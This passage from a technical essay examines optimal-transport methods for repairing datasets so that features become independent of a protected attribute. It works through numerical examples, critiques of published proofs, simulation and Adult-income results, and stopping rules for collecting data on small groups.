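Demographic parity holds when the two groups' pass rates are equal, so that their ratio is 1. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses a stronger version, in which the model's scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the pass rates are equal for every pass mark.

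These measures describe one model, but a repaired dataset may serve many. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ covers all of them, because it is the largest gap in selection rates that any rule based on the features can produce. If a classifier selects a share $a$ of group 0, it selects at most $a+d_{TV}$ of group 1, so

$$\mathrm{DI}(g)\ge\frac{a}{a+d_{TV}}.$$

A classifier that selects 30 per cent of group 0 is therefore guaranteed a ratio of at least 0.8 only if $d_{TV}$ is at most 0.075. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues also proved that the lowest possible error rate in predicting $S$ from the features, averaged over the two groups, is $(1-d_{TV})/2$. An analyst can therefore check a dataset by trying to predict $S$ from it, as Feldman and colleagues proposed.

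Langbridge and colleagues ask for independence within each level of the unprotected attribute $U$, written $(X\perp S)\mid U$. Among graduates, for example, the features should have the same distribution in both groups, and likewise among non-graduates. Their dependence measure $E$ shows how far a dataset is from this condition. Let $f(x\mid s,u)$ be the density of the features in group $s$ at level $u$. Then

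$$E_u=\tfrac12 D\big[f(x\mid 0,u)\,\|\,f(x\mid 1,u)\big]+\tfrac12 D\big[f(x\mid 1,u)\,\|\,f(x\mid 0,u)\big],\qquad E=\sum_u\Pr[u]\,E_u.$$

Here $D[p\,\|\,q]=\int p\log(p/q)$ is the KL divergence used in unbalanced transport, written for densities. The formula averages the divergence in both directions because $D[p\,\|\,q]$ and $D[q\,\|\,p]$ usually differ.

Suppose test scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 10 in every group. If the two groups' means differ by $\delta$ at some level of $U$, then $E_u=\delta^2/200$. A gap of 10 points among graduates gives 0.5, and a gap of 5 points among non-graduates gives 0.125. If 40 per cent of people are graduates, $E=0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.125=0.275$. Unlike the ratio, $E$ does not depend on a pass mark, but it depends on how the analyst estimates the densities.

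### Whether to hold education fixed

Comparing people with the same education can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the overall rates, or hide one that does. The table shows two invented datasets.

| | Dataset A, group 0 | Dataset A, group 1 | Dataset B, group 0 | Dataset B, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the group | 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Graduates who pass | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
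| Non-graduates who pass | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone who passes | 36% | 36% | 26% | 38% |

In dataset A the overall ratio is exactly 1, although graduates in group 0 pass much less often than graduates in group 1. In dataset B people with the same education pass equally often, but the overall ratio is 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. Langbridge and colleagues describe their condition as necessary for independence without conditioning on $U$. Dataset A shows that it is not necessary, and dataset B that it is not sufficient either.

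They condition because they want to repair only the unfairness the model is responsible for. They call it model unfairness if equally educated people get different predictions, and structural or societal unfairness if one group has had less education.

The objection to holding education fixed is that education may itself be the barrier. In *Griggs*, the court made the company stop using high-school diplomas in hiring. An analysis that compared only people with the same schooling would have left out the diploma's effect, which was central to the case. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former chair of the Commission, suggests judging such cases by the test civil rights law applies to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. If the job does not require a degree, there is little reason to hold education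 fixed.

Chiappa and colleagues describe a similar choice in college admissions. Suppose women apply more often to departments with low admission rates. It is unfair to treat a woman and a man differently when they have the same qualifications and apply to the same department. But if women's overall admission rate is lower because of the departments they choose, the difference could count as fair in terms of the college's responsibility. Someone has to decide whether it does before the repair starts, because the data alone are not enough to decide it.

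### Six scores by hand

Three people in group 0 score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, and three in group 1 score 50, 60 and 80. All six have the same level of $U$. To repair the scores, the analyst pairs people across the groups by rank and replaces both scores in each pair with their average.

| Rank in the group | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40 | 50 | 45 |
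| Middle | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Highest | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Share passing at 58 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The ratio of pass rates rises from 0.5 to 1, and it would be 1 for any other pass mark up to 70, since both groups now have the same scores. Pairing in rank order is the optimal coupling for squared distance, which averages 200 across the pairs. Pairing 50 with 50, 60 with 60 and 40 with 80 would raise the average to 533.

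With the pass mark at 58, the repair equalizes pass rates by failing one more person in group 1. Nobody else in group 0 passes, so the number of people who pass falls from three to two. With a mark of 54, two people in each group would pass, so whoever sets the mark still decides how many do.

The repair also treats people with equal scores differently. The person in group 0 who scored 60 moves to 70 and passes, while the person in group 1 who scored 60 moves to 55 and fails. Feldman and colleagues see a legal difficulty in this. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer set aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court found that this was itself discrimination against the majority group.

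### From one feature to several

Feldman and colleagues introduced this kind of repair for single features. Let $F_s(y)$ be the share of group $s$ with a value of at most $y$, and let $F_A^{-1}(r)$ be the median, across groups, of the values at rank $r$. The repaired value is

$$\bar y=F_A^{-1}\big(F_s(y)\big).$$

With two groups, the median score at each rank is the midpoint of the two groups' scores. In the paper's invented example, women's scores on a college admission test have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. The repaired scores have mean 475 and standard deviation 75 in both groups. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, so a selector can still prefer the stronger candidates.

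The loss of accuracy varied widely across the experiments. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the two classes. On the Adult Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a full repair by gender reduced accuracy from about 74 to 72 per cent. On a German credit dataset, a full repair by age reduced it from about 72 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

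Repairing each feature separately can leave the groups easy to tell apart. Suppose group 0 has the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) and group 1 has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so Feldman and colleagues' repair changes nothing. But a classifier that checks whether the two features are equal identifies the group every time.

Del Barrio and colleagues therefore transport all the features together. Later work cites the conference version of their paper, Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019), which has the same title. The common distribution is the groups' Wasserstein barycentre, the $\nu$ that minimises

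$$\pi_0W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu)+\pi_1W_2^2(\mu_1,\nu),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the two groups' distributions and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are their shares of the population. With two groups, it is enough to find the optimal coupling $\gamma$ between them and place each matched pair's mass at a point on the line between its members. In the example, (0, 0) can pair with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0). With equal shares, both groups then move to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5).

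When the groups have different sizes, one person may have several partners. The pointwise formula uses the average partner, weighted by mass:

$$x'_{0,i}=(1-t)\,x_{0,i}+t\,n_0\sum_j\gamma_{ij}x_{1,j},\qquad x'_{1,j}=(1-t)\,n_1\sum_i\gamma_{ij}x_{0,i}+t\,x_{1,j}.$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes, and $t$ is the weight on group 1. Langbridge and colleagues call this geometric repair.

Setting $t=\pi_1$ minimizes total movement, but most of that movement is in the smaller group. If nine people in ten belong to group 1, group 0 moves nine-tenths of the way and group 1 one-tenth. Langbridge and colleagues choose $t=\tfrac12$ so that both groups move equally far. In this example, that raises the average squared movement from $0.09\,W_2^2$ to $0.25\,W_2^2$, where $W_2$ is the distance between the two groups.

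Averaging each record's partners can leave the two groups with different distributions. Suppose group 0 has only the scores 40 and 60, while group 1 still has 50, 60 and 80. With $t=\tfrac12$, the formula moves group 0 to 46.7 and 66.7 and group 1 to 45, 55 and 70. The groups now have the same average, but with a pass mark of 58 their pass rates are one half and one third. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each record into one weighted copy per partner. Both groups then have the scores 45, 50, 60 and 70, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The ratio of their pass rates is exactly 1, but some people now have two scores, one above the pass mark and one below it.

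The methods were compared on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute $S$ and five numerical features. The classifiers were trained on unrepaired records, and then 2,500 test records were repaired.

| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
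| Pointwise formula | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

All three repairs removed most of the disparity, and splitting the records reduced accuracy the least. It is unclear which method is fairest, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for every repaired ratio includes 1. Education level was one of the five features, so these repairs also removed differences in education that Langbridge and colleagues would keep.

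### Partial repair

An analyst who does not want a full repair can move each record only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the common distribution. Feldman and colleagues introduced this option and called it geometric repair. The distance between a group's original and repaired distributions is $\lambda$ times the distance for a full repair.

After a partial repair, the groups can still be just as easy to tell apart. Del Barrio and colleagues consider two groups with no values in common. Suppose group 0's values are spread evenly from −3 to −2 and group 1's from 2 to 3. After 80 per cent of a full repair, group 0 lies between −1 and 0 and group 1 between 0 and 1. A pass mark of 0 would still pass everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0.

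Random repair moves each record all the way to the common distribution with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This multiplies $d_{TV}$ by $1-\lambda$, so every increase in $\lambda$ makes the groups harder to distinguish. On the Adult data, logistic regression with random repair reached the target ratio of 0.8 at $\lambda=0.3$, with an error of 20.7 per cent. Moving every record part of the way required $\lambda=0.55$ and gave an error of 21.4 per cent. The drawback of random repair is that two people with identical records can receive different repaired values by chance.

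### A bound on the accuracy lost

Del Barrio and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that a full repair adds. Let $\eta_s(x)$ be the probability that someone in group $s$ with features $x$ has label 1, and suppose that it changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. The repair moves $x$ to $T_s(x)$. The argument has three steps:

1. The best classifier predicts 1 when $\eta_s(x)>\tfrac12$. Moving the point changes the prediction only if $\eta_s(x)$ and $\eta_s(T_s(x))$ are on opposite sides of one half. The extra error at that point is then $|2\eta_s(x)-1|$, which is at most $2\,|\eta_s(x)-\eta_s(T_s(x))|$.
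2. This is at most $2K$ times the distance the point moves.
3. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. The barycentre makes that square root as small as possible, at $\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\,W_2(\mu_0,\mu_1)$.

Together the steps give

$$\text{extra error}\le 2K\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1}\;W_2(\mu_0,\mu_1).$$

The 2018 paper includes an extra factor of $\sqrt2$, which the argument does not need, and its last line drops the square root. In the six-score example, $W_2$ is $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1. If one point on the test changes the probability of label 1 by at most 0.01, the repair adds at most about 14 percentage points of error.

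The proof does not establish the theorem as stated. Step 1 uses $\eta_s$, so the classifier must know which group each person belongs to, but the theorem is about classifiers that use only the repaired features. Suppose the two groups are the same size and have the same distribution of features, but 90 per cent of group 0 and 10 per cent of group 1 have label 1, whatever their features. No repair is necessary, so the bound is zero. A classifier that knows $S$ can be wrong only 10 per cent of the time, while one that uses only the features is wrong half the time.

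The bound holds if $\eta_0=\eta_1$, meaning that people with the same features have the same chance of label 1 in both groups. Otherwise it covers the accuracy lost by moving the features but not the accuracy lost by withholding $S$. Both losses are measured against the recorded labels. If those labels come from discriminatory decisions, as Feldman and colleagues note, lower accuracy may be the desired result.

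Other methods do not change the features. *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* (2020) adjusts a model's predictions after training. In *FairWASP*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues reweight the records, partly because altering customer or patient data may be unethical or illegal.

### No repaired value for a new record

The pointwise formula needs a row of the coupling for every record in group 0 and a column for every record in group 1. In the six-score example, a new applicant from group 0 with a score of 55 has no row, so the formula gives no repaired score. Since 50 moved to 55 and 60 moved to 70, a repaired score halfway between those two results, 62.5, seems reasonable, but it requires an extra rule.

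The analyst could instead add the new applicant and solve the transport problem again, but that changes the repaired scores of people already in the data. With the applicant's score of 55 included, the person in group 0 with a score of 50 would move to 53.3 instead of 55. *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data* (De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo, 2025) adds that solving the problem again takes a lot of computation when records keep arriving, and introduces a smooth map that also covers new points. Langbridge and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale, because almost none of the records in their archive were available when they designed the repair.

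## Designing a repair on a small dataset and applying it to an archive

The pointwise formula cannot repair new records because its coupling links particular people. Langbridge and colleagues instead build couplings between points on a fixed grid of values, a method they call distributional repair. An analyst can then repair a new value using the rows of the coupling for the grid points on either side of it. The analyst designs the repair once, on the research data, and applies it to archive records one at a time.

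Langbridge and colleagues set five requirements for the repair. It should change the data's distribution as little as possible, work on records that were not used to design it, need little computation on large datasets, and treat each level of $U$ separately. Every archive record must also have a value of $S$, because the two groups need different corrections. In their job-application example, most applicants never gave their religion or gender identity, so someone would have to estimate $S$ for the archive before the repair could start. Their method does not include that estimation.

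### Designing the repair

The design handles each feature and each level of $U$ on its own. For the ages of graduates, the steps are:

1. Find the lowest and highest age among all graduates in the research data, and place $n_Q$ equally spaced grid points from one to the other. Both groups use the same grid.
2. For each group $s$, estimate the share of people at each grid point $q$ from the recorded ages $x_{s,i}$:

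$$p_{s,q}\ \propto\ \sum_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(q-x_{s,i})^2}{2h^2}\Big).$$

3. Compute the common distribution $\nu$ on the same grid, with equal weight on the two estimated distributions, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$.
4. For each group, find the cheapest coupling $\pi_s$ between $\mu_s$ and $\nu$, with squared distance as the cost.

Step 2 uses a Gaussian kernel, which spreads each record over the grid points near it. With grid points ten apart and a bandwidth $h$ of 5, a single record at 43 puts 67 per cent of its mass at 40, 30 per cent at 50 and 3 per cent at 30. The bandwidth is set by Silverman's rule, a common version of which is $1.06\,\sigma n^{-1/5}$ for $n$ records with standard deviation $\sigma$, so 250 scores with a standard deviation of 10 give a bandwidth of about 3.5. The estimate is always a little wider than the data, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

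A small invented example shows steps 3 and 4. Suppose the estimates for a test score, with the smallest shares rounded to zero, put half of group 0 at 40 and half at 50. Group 1 has 15 per cent of its members at 40, 60 per cent at 60 and 25 per cent at 70. On this grid, one cheapest common distribution has 15 per cent at 40, 60 per cent at 50 and 25 per cent at 60. The two couplings are:

| Mass moved | To 40 | To 50 | To 60 |
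|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, from 40 (0.50) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Group 0, from 50 (0.50) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group 1, from 40 (0.15) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1, from 60 (0.60) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Group 1, from 70 (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both groups end with the same shares at each score, but this common distribution is not unique here. Matching the groups by rank pairs a 50 in group 0 with a 60 in group 1 for a quarter of the mass. The midpoint, 55, is not on the grid, and moving that mass to 60 would give the same transport cost as moving it to 50. Such ties matter less on a finer grid.

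The grid also reduces the computation needed to design the repair. According to Langbridge and colleagues, the time for an exact solver grows roughly with $n_Q^3\log n_Q$, where $n_Q$ is the number of grid points, and does not depend on the number of records. If each group had 2,500 research records, a coupling between individual records would have 6.25 million entries, compared with 62,500 on a 250-point grid, and the exact solver would need more than a thousand times as many operations. A dataset with $d$ features needs $2d$ couplings for each level of $U$.

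### Repairing an archive value

To repair an archive value $x$ from group $s$, the algorithm makes two random choices:

1. Find the grid points just below and just above $x$, and choose one of them at random in proportion to nearness. If $\zeta$ is the lower point and $\zeta'$ the upper one, the probability of the upper point is

$$\tau=\frac{x-\zeta}{\zeta'-\zeta}.$$

2. Take the row of $\pi_s$ for the chosen point, divide it by its total so that it adds up to 1, and draw the repaired value with those probabilities.

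Suppose an applicant in group 0 scored 43, and the grid points are ten apart. Then $\tau=0.3$, so the algorithm uses the row for 40 with probability 0.7 and the row for 50 with probability 0.3. After division by their totals, the row for 40 sends 0.3 of its mass to 40 and 0.7 to 50, and the row for 50 sends half to 50 and half to 60. The repaired score is therefore

- 40 with probability $0.7\times0.3=0.21$,
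- 50 with probability $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.5=0.64$,
- 60 with probability $0.3\times0.5=0.15$.

The first random choice preserves the average score, since $0.7\times40+0.3\times50=43$. Always rounding down would lower scores by about half a grid step on average. The second random choice gives each person a single destination, which keeps one record per person. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split a person's record into several weighted copies. Over many applicants, both methods send the same share to each destination.

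The same table shows why the kernel is necessary. Group 1 has no mass at 50 in the rounded figures, so its row for 50 is empty, and a group 1 applicant with a value of 43 would get no repaired value three times in ten. A Gaussian kernel never falls to zero, so every row has some mass before rounding.

Because the repair involves random choices, two people with the same record can get different results. Two applicants in group 0 who both scored 43 would receive different repaired scores 52 per cent of the time. The order of applicants can also change. Someone in group 0 who scored 50 receives 50 or 60 with equal probability, and has a 7.5 per cent chance of ending up below someone in the same group who scored 43. The rank-based repair of Feldman and colleagues never reverses the order of two people in the same group.

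A finer grid reduces this effect. An exact coupling on a line usually sends the mass at one grid point to a few neighbouring points, so the repaired value varies by only a few grid steps. As the grid gets finer, the coupling approaches a Monge map, which sends each value to a single destination. Langbridge and colleagues suggest that this could make the repair fairer to individuals, because people with similar features would get similar corrections. They also allow Sinkhorn's algorithm as the solver, but a finer grid then helps less. If the two distributions have similar spreads, entropic regularisation leaves the repaired value with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on any fine grid, which is 5 points for $\varepsilon=50$.

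De-Diego and colleagues avoid randomness. They start from the optimal map between the research records of the two groups and extend it in two stages. The first stage divides almost all of the feature space into regions and sends every point in a region to the same destination. The second smooths the jumps between regions. Both stages preserve cyclical monotonicity, which for a single feature means that a higher original value never receives a lower repaired value. The method handles several features at once and gives identical records identical repairs. The researchers recommend it for repairing test records in cross-validation and new records after deployment, provided the distribution has not changed.

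### One feature at a time

Langbridge and colleagues repair each feature separately because a joint grid would be too large. With 50 points per feature, a joint grid for five features would have more than 300 million points, compared with 250 in total for five separate grids.

The design ignores how features vary together, so it shares the weakness of Feldman and colleagues' repair, which can leave the groups easy to tell apart. The algorithm also draws each feature's repaired value at random, independently of the others. This can weaken links between features within a group, and a model trained on the repaired data may need those links.

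Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect the correlation between features and leave its effect to future work. Their experiments could not have detected this effect because they calculated the dependence measure $E$ for one feature at a time. In their simulation, the features were also independent within each group.

### The simulation

The simulated data had two features, two levels of $U$ and two groups, with 500 research records and 5,000 archive records. Within each level of $U$, the groups' averages differed by 1 on both features, and each feature had a standard deviation of 1. The grid had 50 points, and the figures are averages over 200 runs. A lower $E$ means less dependence on $S$.

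| Repair | Research, feature 1 | Research, feature 2 | Archive, feature 1 | Archive, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.49 | 7.27 | 6.28 | 6.38 |
| Distributional | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Geometric | 0.007 | 0.007 | – | – |

The repair removed about 93 per cent of the measured dependence from archive records that were not used to design it, compared with about 99 per cent from the research data. This gap is expected because the couplings fit sampling noise in the 500 research records as well as the underlying distribution. Some archive values also fell outside the range of the research data.

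On the research data, geometric repair left an $E$ of 0.007, about thirteen times lower than the 0.090 left by the grid-based repair. Both values are small compared with the original 7.5, and Langbridge and colleagues describe geometric repair as slightly better, but an analyst who only needs to repair the research data has no reason to use the grid.

Before the repair, $E$ is 6 or 7, but the formula in the previous section gives 0.5 for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart. Either the simulation differed from its description, or the density estimates inflated $E$. The second is plausible because $E$ contains the logarithm of a ratio of densities, and where one group has many records and the other almost none, a small error in the second density can make that ratio far too large. The archive's repaired value of 0.39 can therefore be compared only with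 the 6.28 calculated in the same way on the same number of records, not with the theoretical 0.5.

When Langbridge and colleagues increased the research data from 25 records to 750, $E$ fell and then levelled off by about 500, which they describe as 10 per cent of the archive. The accuracy of an estimated distribution depends on the number of records used to estimate it, not on the size of the archive, so the percentage is not a useful rule. If 500 records are enough for an archive of 5,000, they are also enough for one of five million from the same distribution, but 100 records would not be enough for an archive of 1,000.

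When they varied the grid from 5 points to 50, $E$ stopped improving at about 30. The values at one level of $U$ span roughly six standard deviations in this simulation, so 30 points are about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. That spacing is a better guide for other data than the number 30, since a feature with a few extreme values needs many more points to reach the same spacing. They advise increasing the number of points until $E$ stops changing. They expect the grid to matter more for damage than for $E$, but did not measure damage in this paper.

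They did so in their next one. In *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* (Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten, 2024), damage is the average divergence between each group's original distribution and its repaired one,

$$D=\sum_{u}\Pr[u]\sum_s\Pr[s\mid u]\;D\big[f(x\mid s,u)\,\|\,f'(x\mid s,u)\big],$$

where $f'$ is the density after the repair. This guards against a trivial solution. Replacing every value with the same constant would remove all dependence on $S$, along with everything else in the data.

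If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 and two groups are 10 points apart, moving both groups to the midpoint shifts each by 5 points and causes damage of $5^2/(2\cdot 10^2)=0.125$. Moving one group all the way to the other causes damage of 0.5 to the group that moves and none to the other. If the groups are the same size, the average is 0.25, twice the damage of the midpoint repair, though both repairs remove the same dependence.

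The new test used 500 runs on simulated groups, each a mixture of two normal distributions. The original paper's method, distributional repair, left about 1.1 per cent of the dependence in the research data and 1.5 per cent in the archive, if the logarithms in the published table are natural. Geometric repair left about 0.02 per cent in the research data. Distributional repair did less damage, 0.31 on the research data and 0.33 on the archive, compared with 0.39 for geometric repair. Langbridge and colleagues think the lower damage probably results from the remaining dependence, so it does not show that the method is more efficient.

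### The Adult income data

The real-data test used the Adult Income records, with sex as the protected attribute and college education as $U$. Langbridge and colleagues repaired two features, age and weekly working hours. They left out capital gains and losses because their distributions were already nearly identical for men and women. The research data had 10,000 records, the archive had 35,222, and the grid had 250 points.

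| Repair | Research, age | Research, hours | Archive, age | Archive, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.108 | 2.700 | 0.546 | 1.311 |
| Distributional | 0.339 | 0.532 | 0.310 | 0.367 |
| Geometric | 0.195 | 2.126 | – | – |

The repair worked less well on the archive than in the simulation. It removed 72 per cent of the measured dependence for hours and 43 per cent for age. Langbridge and colleagues report a roughly threefold reduction in the archive, but that figure is for the two features added together, and the reduction for age alone was less than twofold.

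Even before the repair, $E$ was twice as high in the research data as in the archive. Langbridge and colleagues take this as a sign that the data are not stationary, meaning that the two parts do not come from the same distribution. Sample size could also explain the difference. In the simulation, both parts were drawn from the same distribution, and $E$ was still higher in the smaller research sample, at 7.49 against 6.28. If the 10,000 Adult records were a random draw from the full dataset, the two parts would also share a distribution, and the difference would have to come from the way $E$ is estimated.

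Another reason to doubt the absolute values here is that the value of 0.546 would suggest a surprisingly large age difference between men and women with similar education. For two normal distributions with the same spread, an $E$ of 0.546 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart.

After the repair, the remaining dependence for age was about the same in the research data (0.339) as in the archive (0.310), but in the simulation it was more than four times as high in the archive. The remaining dependence for age therefore probably comes from the method, such as the smoothing or the random draws, and collecting more research data might not reduce it much. Geometric repair left a dependence of 0.195 for age in the research data.

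For working hours, distributional repair did much better than geometric repair, which reduced $E$ only from 2.700 to 2.126, probably because many people report exactly 40 hours. Geometric repair replaces each person's value with an average over their partners in the other group, so large blocks of men and women can land on slightly different values. $E$ compares the densities at each value without accounting for the distance between values, so a block at 41.2 and another at 41.5 can count as a large difference. Distributional repair avoids this because it moves both groups onto the same grid of points.

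These experiments measured only $E$. Langbridge and colleagues did not train a classifier on the repaired archive, so the results do not show how much the repair would narrow the gap in selection rates or reduce accuracy. Del Barrio and colleagues had earlier measured both effects on the Adult data, but their repair did not take education into account, so their results cannot stand in for the missing measurements.

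### What the repair takes from JDOT

Langbridge and colleagues mention JDOT once, in their introduction, where they describe their repair as "inspired by approaches in domain adaptation" and cite the 2017 paper. Both methods use optimal transport to learn something from a dataset with extra information, then apply the result to a dataset without it or to later records, but their details have little in common.

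| | JDOT | Archive repair |
|---|---|---|
| The coupling links | source records to target records | one group's grid points to the common distribution |
| Cost of a match | distance between inputs plus label loss | squared distance between feature values |
| What the method learns | a predictor for the target | one coupling per group, feature and level of $U$ |
| Use of the second dataset in learning | its unlabelled inputs | none |
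| Assumed relation between the datasets | their joint distributions differ | they share one distribution |
| Needed for each new record | the inputs | the features, $U$ and $S$ |

The repair is designed without the label $Y$, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000, so it omits the label term that distinguishes JDOT from earlier transport methods. $S$ determines which coupling a record uses, but it is not part of the cost.

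The repair has no predictor and solves each transport problem once, so it cannot get stuck because of a bad starting predictor, as JDOT can. But it is designed using only the research data, so it cannot learn from the archive.

The two methods also start from opposite premises, since JDOT is designed for source and target distributions that differ, while the archive repair requires stationarity. Langbridge and colleagues rightly compare the research data to a training set and the archive to a test set, because applying the repair to an archive means generalising from a sample, whereas domain adaptation deals with a change of distribution. In their follow-up paper, they call the stationarity assumption "particularly restrictive" and leave drifting data to future work.

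The archive repair is perhaps closest to the older domain adaptation method that transports only the inputs. Courty and colleagues describe not having to learn an explicit transformation as an advantage of JDOT, and they credit earlier transport research with maps that extend to unseen samples. The archive repair is also a map that extends to unseen samples, but it moves both groups to a midpoint, while the older method moves the source all the way to the target.

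JDOT could be more useful for estimating the archive's missing protected attributes, a step that Langbridge and colleagues leave out. With the research data as the source, the archive as the target and the protected attribute $S$ as the label, JDOT could also allow for a shift in the features between the two datasets. The earlier warnings about wrong matches and unequal group sizes would then apply to the estimates of $S$.

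Another way to bring in more of JDOT is to include the outcome labels in the repair. Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell (2025), in *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation*, compute common distributions with a cost on features and labels together:

$$d(z,z')^2=\|x-x'\|^2+\beta\,\|y-y'\|^2 .$$

Dividing by $\beta$ gives JDOT's cost with $\alpha=1/\beta$ and squared loss. In their domain adaptation tests, common distributions that used labels did consistently better than those that ignored them. A fairness repair could use the same cost to align the joint distribution of features and outcomes, $P(X,Y\mid S)$, across groups. It would not need JDOT's predictor, because the outcomes are already known in both groups.

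Aligning the two groups' outcomes means changing some of the recorded outcomes. Suppose 10 per cent of group 0 and 30 per cent of group 1 have a favourable outcome on record, and the two groups have equal weight. Langbridge and colleagues' repair would change only the features. A complete joint repair would give both groups a favourable share of 20 per cent and turn some people's outcomes into probabilities between 0 and 1. That may be appropriate if the outcomes are past hiring decisions that were discriminatory. If they record whether people repaid their loans, the repaired dataset would contain repayments that never happened and omit some that did.

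## Small groups and values the research data never contained

Research data often contain very few records from some groups, and an archive usually contains values that no research record had. The two problems are connected because a new member of a small group is more likely to have a value outside the range of that group's research records. If the group has $n$ records and the new member comes from the same distribution, the chance of this for a given feature is $2/(n+1)$, or about one in 250 for a group of 500 and one in 13 for a group of 25.

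Langbridge and colleagues assume in their grid-based repair that every archive value lies within the range of the research data, although they accept that some may not. One later method addresses small groups by collecting records until every group has enough, and another handles values outside the range by extending the repair to every possible value.

### How a small group spoils both repairs

Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the true averages are 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The analyst has only 25 research records from group 0, and they happen to average 52. The gap looks like 8 points, so the analyst moves each group's scores 4 points towards the other's. The true averages become 54 and 56. Group 1's correction is also wrong, however many records it has, because it depends on group 0's estimated average.

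The gap that remains equals the error in the estimated gap. For two normal distributions with the same spread, and counting only the errors in the two averages, the expected dependence after the repair is

$$E=\tfrac12\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big),$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of research records. With 25 and 475 records this is 0.021, and with 250 in each group it is 0.004. Adding a million records to the larger group would only reduce 0.021 to 0.020.

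Groups shrink quickly when an analyst compares people on several attributes at once. Two yes-or-no attributes give four subgroups, but seven give 128, so 500 research records would average fewer than four per subgroup.

### A rule for when to stop collecting

In their follow-up paper, Langbridge and colleagues collect research records for each combination of $U$ and $S$ until a stopping rule indicates that the analyst knows its distribution well enough. Let $\hat n$ be the number of records at which the rule stops for a subgroup, and $p$ the subgroup's share of the population. The subgroup suffers representation bias in a dataset of $n$ records if

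$$p\,n<\hat n .$$

Other definitions require a minimum ratio between group sizes or a minimum count, which the analyst has to choose in advance. Here the minimum comes from the rule, but the analyst still has to choose the rule's threshold.

For one subgroup and one feature, the rule works as follows:

1. Start with a guess $\hat F_0$ at the distribution, and decide how many records the guess is worth, $\nu_0$. The experiments used a flat distribution worth a thousandth of one record.
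2. After $k$ records, estimate the distribution as

$$\hat F_k=\frac{\nu_0\hat F_0+\sum_{j=1}^k\delta(x_j)}{\nu_0+k},$$

   where $\delta(x_j)$ puts one unit of mass at the value $x_j$.
3. Describe the remaining uncertainty with a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over possible distributions. It is centred on $\hat F_k$ and narrows as $k$ grows.
4. Cut the line into cells at the observed values. The Dirichlet process then gives a probability distribution $D_k$ over the shares of the population in the cells.
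5. Stop when the KL divergence of $D_k$ from $D_{k-1}$ falls below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments.

Suppose scores fall into $K$ fixed, equally common bands, and the next record lands in a band that already holds $m$ of the $n$ earlier ones. The divergence is then about $\tfrac12(1/m-1/n)$, or $(K-1)/(2n)$ when the bands have filled evenly. It drops below 0.01 after about 200 records with five bands and 2,450 with fifty. Langbridge and colleagues likewise found that the rule stops sooner on data with fewer categories.

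With a continuous feature, every record creates a new cell, so the counts never build up and this calculation no longer explains why the divergence should fall. Langbridge and colleagues say that in practice they smooth the sequence of divergences with a procedure from an earlier paper by Quinn and Kárný.

The rule measures how much the latest record changed the estimate, not how far the estimate is from the truth. In 500 simulations from one mixture of two normal distributions, the number of records at which the rule stopped did not depend on which records were drawn. Langbridge and colleagues treat this as a strength, but it also suggests that, for a given kind of data, the rule behaves much like a fixed sample size. A poor initial guess made the rule stop later, so it needed more records but did not lose accuracy.

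The rule does not make protected attributes easier to collect. In the Adult data, women with at most a high-school education make up 14.6 per cent of the records. If the rule required 500 of them, the analyst would need a random sample of about 3,400 people. For a subgroup with 1.25 per cent of the population, the number is 40,000. An employer whose research data come from a voluntary staff survey may have no way to get more. Langbridge and colleagues acknowledge that such records are often expensive and require legal and privacy protections. They suggest that an analyst could start repairing the subgroups that finish early while collecting records for the others.

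### A repair built on the records

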